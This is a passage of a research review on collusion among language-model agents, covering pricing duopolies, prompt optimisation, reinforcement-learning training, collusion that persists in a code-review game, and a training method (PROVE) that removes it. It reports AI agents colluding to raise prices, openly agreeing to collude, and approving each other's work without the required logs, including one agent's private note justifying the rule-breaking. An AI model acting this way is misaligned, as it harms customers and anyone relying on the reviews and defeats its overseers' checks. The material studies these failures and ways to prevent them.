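Q-learners start with no knowledge of markets and learn to price only from their own profits. A large language model's pretraining text already includes descriptions of price wars, discounts and cartels, so a firm can have it set prices with a written prompt and no further training. In each round the model receives the prompt, a record of recent prices and profits, and often its own earlier notes, and replies with a price. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so anything it learns about its rival is stored only in the record and notes. This can be enough for a model to adapt to a new rival, as in the co-player inference that Weis and colleagues study.

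Reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights. Anyone trying to stop the model from colluding can therefore change its prompt, its memory or its weights, but changing the wrong one may not stop it.

### Prompted models in the pricing game

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer started this line of work in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two GPT-4 agents played the standard duopoly for 300 rounds. Their prompt asked for high long-run profit and did not mention coordination. According to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and seemingly innocuous changes of wording affected how far they rose. The agents often expressed concern about price wars in their written plans, and Fish and colleagues took this concern to be part of the mechanism.

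Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, question whether such agents enforce their high prices. Part of the evidence in the 2024 paper was that an agent tended to charge more after its rival had charged more. But a firm that only maximises its current profit also matches roughly 30 to 40% of a rival's price cut. Tran and Yu found the same statistical pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, when its instructions made only the current round count, so that it had no reason to punish its rival.

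Tran and Yu adapt the forced-deviation test to agents whose answers are partly random. They copy a running market, including each agent's history, notes and random seeds, and force one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round. If both firms were charging 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, the rival's response is 1 if it charges 1.63 in the next round and 0 if it ignores the cut. Tran and Yu call the response punishment only if it exceeds that of a firm making best replies and the cut is not profitable.

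Of nine prompted models, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched them in full, with a response of 1.01 compared with 0.37 for a best reply, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight 100-round sessions. Many of the other models appeared to choose prices based on how the numbers looked. Tran and Yu used their own prompt to test six open-weight models, one of them both with and without reasoning. Multiplying every amount of money by ten shifted six of the seven price indices, even though it changes nothing about the market. Open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their answers, but none retaliated, so an agent's written plans are poor evidence of its strategy.

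### Models from different companies

Frozen Q-learners from different training runs lose most of their markup when they meet. Prompted models need no joint training, and some pairs from different companies reach high prices at once. Lee studied this in a four-firm version of the standard market, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest its company offered, with reasoning at the lowest setting. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each, for 200 rounds per run. These are eight of them, with two firms per model in the pairs:

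| Models in the market | Average price | Collusion index | Average index when each model plays only itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

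The negative index for GPT does not indicate competition. Its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

Opening prices explain much of the rest. Gemini opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50 in every run. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at a higher level. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, prices settled at their opening level of 3.00. Each firm then earned about 0.034 per round, less than half its Nash profit, and could have earned about 0.49 if it alone had cut its price to 2.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but they behaved more like the Q-learners that stop exploring too early than like a cartel.

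Retaliation was rare once prices had settled. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude only 18%. DeepSeek could therefore charge 1.79 while Gemini charged 1.85, and earn the larger profit. A regulator who looked for the firm that gained most from high prices would identify a follower instead of the firm whose software had led prices up.

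Lee did not force any deviations, so the study does not show how these models would respond to a large price cut. The effects of mixing are also uncertain, because none of the seven remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons on Lee's main test, although the drop in the fully mixed market did on a second test. The ranking comes from one prompt and from cheap models that their makers will soon replace.

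### Optimising a shared prompt

Firms can also have software rewrite the prompt, which changes an agent's behaviour without altering its weights. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tried this with GPT-5.2. Two agents shared one set of strategic instructions, initially empty, and played four duopoly markets for 30 rounds each. A language model then read each agent's records and revised the instructions. Tian told this model to give only general advice, with no specific prices or hidden messages between agents, and repeated the cycle three times.

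The revised instructions told agents to think about their price relative to their rival's, to keep a stable discount or premium, and to avoid ties. One version advised an agent to raise its price as its rival's drifted up. None of these instructions mentions collusion, and each could pass for ordinary business advice. But if both firms follow them, their prices will tend to rise together and neither will have much reason to undercut the other.

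After three rounds of revision, prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit (p = 0.03). Total profit did not change significantly. The unoptimised agents already priced above the competitive level, so optimisation made existing collusion more even and stable. Tian reports that the behaviour carried over to four new markets, but shows this only in graphs, without a statistical test. The result is suggestive at best, because the study used so few markets and did not force any agent to cut its price.

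The optimiser's goal may also have favoured collusion. Tian's appendix gives it as maximising "aggregate profit". If that means the two firms' combined profit, the goal is equivalent to rewarding each firm for its own profit plus its rival's, with a weight of 1 on the rival's profit. A fairer test of whether ordinary profit-seeking leads to collusion would give each firm its own optimiser and prompt.

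Forbidding collusion in the prompt seems to be a weak remedy. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which external enforcement reduced collusion among language models in a Cournot market, but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

### Training a language model to set prices

Tran and Yu also trained language models by reinforcement learning, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows in the pricing game:

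1. The model plays eight sessions of 16 rounds under the same conditions. Its answers are partly random, so the sessions can differ.
2. Each price it chose receives credit for the profit earned in that round and in all later rounds, discounted by 0.9 per round.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average credit for the same round across the eight sessions.
4. It adjusts the weights to make prices with above-average credit more likely and the others less likely.

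For session $k$ and round $t$, the quantity that drives the update is, before scaling,

$$A_{k,t}=G_{k,t}-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{l=1}^{8}G_{l,t},\qquad G_{k,t}=\sum_{\tau\ge t}\gamma^{\tau-t}\,\pi_{k,\tau},$$

where $\pi_{k,\tau}$ is the agent's profit and $\gamma=0.9$. If the model chooses the same prices in all eight sessions, every $A_{k,t}$ is zero and it learns nothing. A Q-learner exploring at random eventually tries every price, whereas GRPO can only reinforce prices that the model already chooses from time to time.

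Tran and Yu trained the model against three kinds of rival. The first was a copy of itself (self-play). The second played tit-for-tat with the model's prices. The third was a cheater that charged the monopoly price but, from the third round on, cut it by 10% to 25% about half the time. The model could stop the cheating for ten rounds by responding to a cut with a price war, which meant charging at least 0.1 less than both the cheater's reduced price and the Nash price.

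They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced a 10% cut. For the first training run of each kind, the results were:

| Rival in training | Usual price | Profit relative to Nash | Response to the cut | Cutter's gain, in Nash profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

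In self-play, the model learned to add a fixed 0.50 to its cost rather than how to compete. The result looks competitive only because 0.50 happens to be close to the Nash markup of 0.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, the Nash markup rose to 4.73, but the model still added 0.50.

The other two pairs charge the same price and earn nearly the same profit, but only the pair trained against the cheater enforces that price. The model trained against tit-for-tat learned not to cut its price because its rival would punish cuts. It had no chance to learn how to respond to a cut, because its rival never cut first. The model trained against the cheater learned to exploit it by copying its last price, which was profitable because the cheater soon returned to the monopoly price. When two models trained this way compete, each matches the other's cuts, which makes large cuts unprofitable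 and so enforces high prices as a by-product.

Training did not reliably produce this enforcement. Tran and Yu trained nine models that differed only in their random seed against the cheater. Seven kept prices high when paired with a copy of themselves, but only four of those enforced the high prices, two of them narrowly. In the other three pairs, a 10% price cut was profitable. The remaining two models got into a price war with their copies. With only nine runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that produce enforcement is 14% to 79%.

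The deterrent is weak because matching takes away little more than the cut brings in. At a price of 2.00, a 10% cut gains 0.395 of a Nash profit. If each copy then repeats the other's last price, the firm that cut its price is undercut one round later and loses 0.434. Even if the copies keep passing the cut back and forth, it is unprofitable only when

$$0.395-0.434\,\delta<0,$$

which requires a discount factor above 0.91. Smaller cuts pay even when the rival matches them. A price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so if both firms moved to 1.90, each would earn slightly more.

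Other training runs gave these results:

| Training | Runs | High prices with a copy | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, GRPO | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cheater, GRPO | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Cheater, proximal policy optimisation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cheater, larger Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Cheater, tabular Q-learning | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| Cheater, GRPO with price wars forced into training | 4 | 4 | 1 |

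None of the language models learned unaided to answer a price cut with a price war, although this would have earned 5% more than matching the cut. The nine models tried it only 5 to 23 times each in about 40,000 answers to a cut. Q-learners learned it in 49 of 50 runs, but with 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen that answer, it learned to wage price wars in all four runs. In three of them, it did so mostly in the situations where it had been trained to, such as after a cut from the monopoly price, so the copies did not deter a 10% cut from the higher price at which they settled. Arslan and colleagues' language model may also have failed to learn to collude by policy gradient alone because it tried a limited range of prices.

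Tran and Yu found one change to training that reliably prevented high prices. When they set $\gamma$ to zero, so that each price received credit only for the current round's profit, Qwen3-0.6B ended close to the Nash price against all three rivals. This method changes the model's weights, and a firm would choose it only if it wanted software that priced competitively.

The prompt still affected prices after training. When Tran and Yu added a reference price of 1.34 to the prompt, below the Nash price, 12 of 19 trained models charged exactly that price in at least 90% of rounds. One model shown 1.70 instead charged a median price of 1.69. A suggested price might therefore lower prices, but a vendor could also raise them by showing the same high price to competing clients.

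These experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters, two firms, and artificial rivals. Some of the high prices disappeared when the currency unit changed. Larger models or longer training might produce strategies that did not appear in these runs.

### What keeps collusion going after it has formed

A designer may discover collusion only after it has begun. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what ends it, using a work-checking game devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). Two agents each judge whether a piece of code has a bug, then review each other's work. An agent may accept the other's work only after receiving its complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, but each message holds only 200, so the complete log never arrives and the rules always require a rejection. But the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the true quality of the work, which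 is usually good, so agents gradually learn to accept without the log. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents do this, which harms whoever relies on the reviews.

This differs from price collusion, where a firm that charges a high price is tempted to undercut. Here, accepting earns an agent more no matter what the other agent does, so there is no defection to deter. The agents can also talk, and nine of the 45 pairs Cahyono studied began with an explicit agreement, so not all of this collusion is tacit.

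Cahyono used GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 15 pairs of each. After a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under different conditions, 1,325 runs in all. The share of collusive episodes afterwards was:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
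| Unexplained penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the incentive did little, because the agents' records still contained their past acceptances and the reasons they had given for them. Deleting part of the record worked for only some models. Deleting all of it worked every time, but this also erases everything useful the agents had learned.

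When one agent was replaced and the reward was stopped, the pair stopped colluding because the newcomer never accepted without the log, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. When the reward continued, collusion returned. It did so within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Using a newcomer from a different company did not prevent this.

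Q-learners' collusion mostly breaks down with a new partner, because the new partner's prices lead them to table entries they have hardly trained. A language model's record can instead hold a general conclusion that applies to any partner, such as that a summary is good enough evidence. Cahyono's explanation fits the results, but it compares agents playing different games. An agent can accept a summary from any partner, whereas a high price is profitable only if the rival also charges one. Cahyono tried a pricing game in a pilot but could not use it, because new agents did not price competitively at the start. It remains unknown whether price collusion between language models is equally persistent.

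For the most effective change, Cahyono kept memory the same, lifted the message limit so that agents could follow the rule, and gave one agent faulty work. Agents that had been colluding then read the logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

### Training agents not to collude

Operators cannot always repair a rule, and wiping memory has drawbacks, so in *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights instead, by training Qwen3.6-27B in a version of the same game with five rounds of messages per episode.

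They first worked out that the agents collude because the rewards favor accepting work without the log. If the other agent's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting without the log earns $10p$ on average and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$. In this game $p$ is about 0.87, so an agent that follows the rule and rejects earns 1.3 instead of 8.7, and is repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong. One agent wrote in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then began to accept.

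A penalty for accepting bad work is a fragile solution. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection costs 1, and a wrong acceptance costs $1+\lambda$. Accepting without the log still pays unless

$$\lambda\ge\frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The penalty must be larger for more competent agents, rising from about 11 at $p=0.87$ to 36 at $p=0.95$.

PROVE avoids this by making the training reward depend on whether the log arrived:

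| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting is always better without the log, whatever the value of $p$. An agent earns the most by judging correctly when the log is included, so it has no reason to reject everything. A simple program checks whether the log arrived. The agents still see the game's original, misleading feedback.

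Luo and colleagues trained the agents with a variant of GRPO that compared each message, verdict or private note with the same step in other runs of the same tasks. Each note received credit for the agent's next verdict. They also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks, since the same weights solve the tasks and write the messages, verdicts and notes. After four updates, a model trained without this reward colluded more and had a task success rate of 80.8%, compared with 86.7% for one trained with it.

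The full training took 192 interactions of six episodes. Luo and colleagues then tested the model on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Collusive episodes | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts accepting without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved correctly, with and without the message limit | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The trained agents still accepted in 92.3% of cases when they received a complete log, almost the same rate as before, so training had not made them reject indiscriminately. When paired with an untrained partner, they accepted without the log in 8.5% of verdicts, while the partner continued to do so in 69%. The prompt and memory were unchanged, so the improvement came from the weights.

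Where agents could send complete logs, the trained model still accepted without one in 33% of its verdicts, down from 47.5%, though in many of these cases the log was nearly complete or differed only in formatting. Luo and colleagues appear to report only one full training run in one environment, so it is unclear how often the method would succeed or whether the habit would carry over to other rules.

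Applying the method to prices would be difficult because it needs a rule that a program can check without trusting the agents, and no document shows whether a firm charged 1.80 because it expected retaliation. CURB has to infer this from price patterns, so it also penalises ordinary competitive reactions. Operators should be more willing to adopt the method than firms would be to adopt CURB. An operator whose agents approve each other's unchecked work bears much of the harm and has a reason to train the behaviour away, while a firm makes more money when its pricing agents collude.
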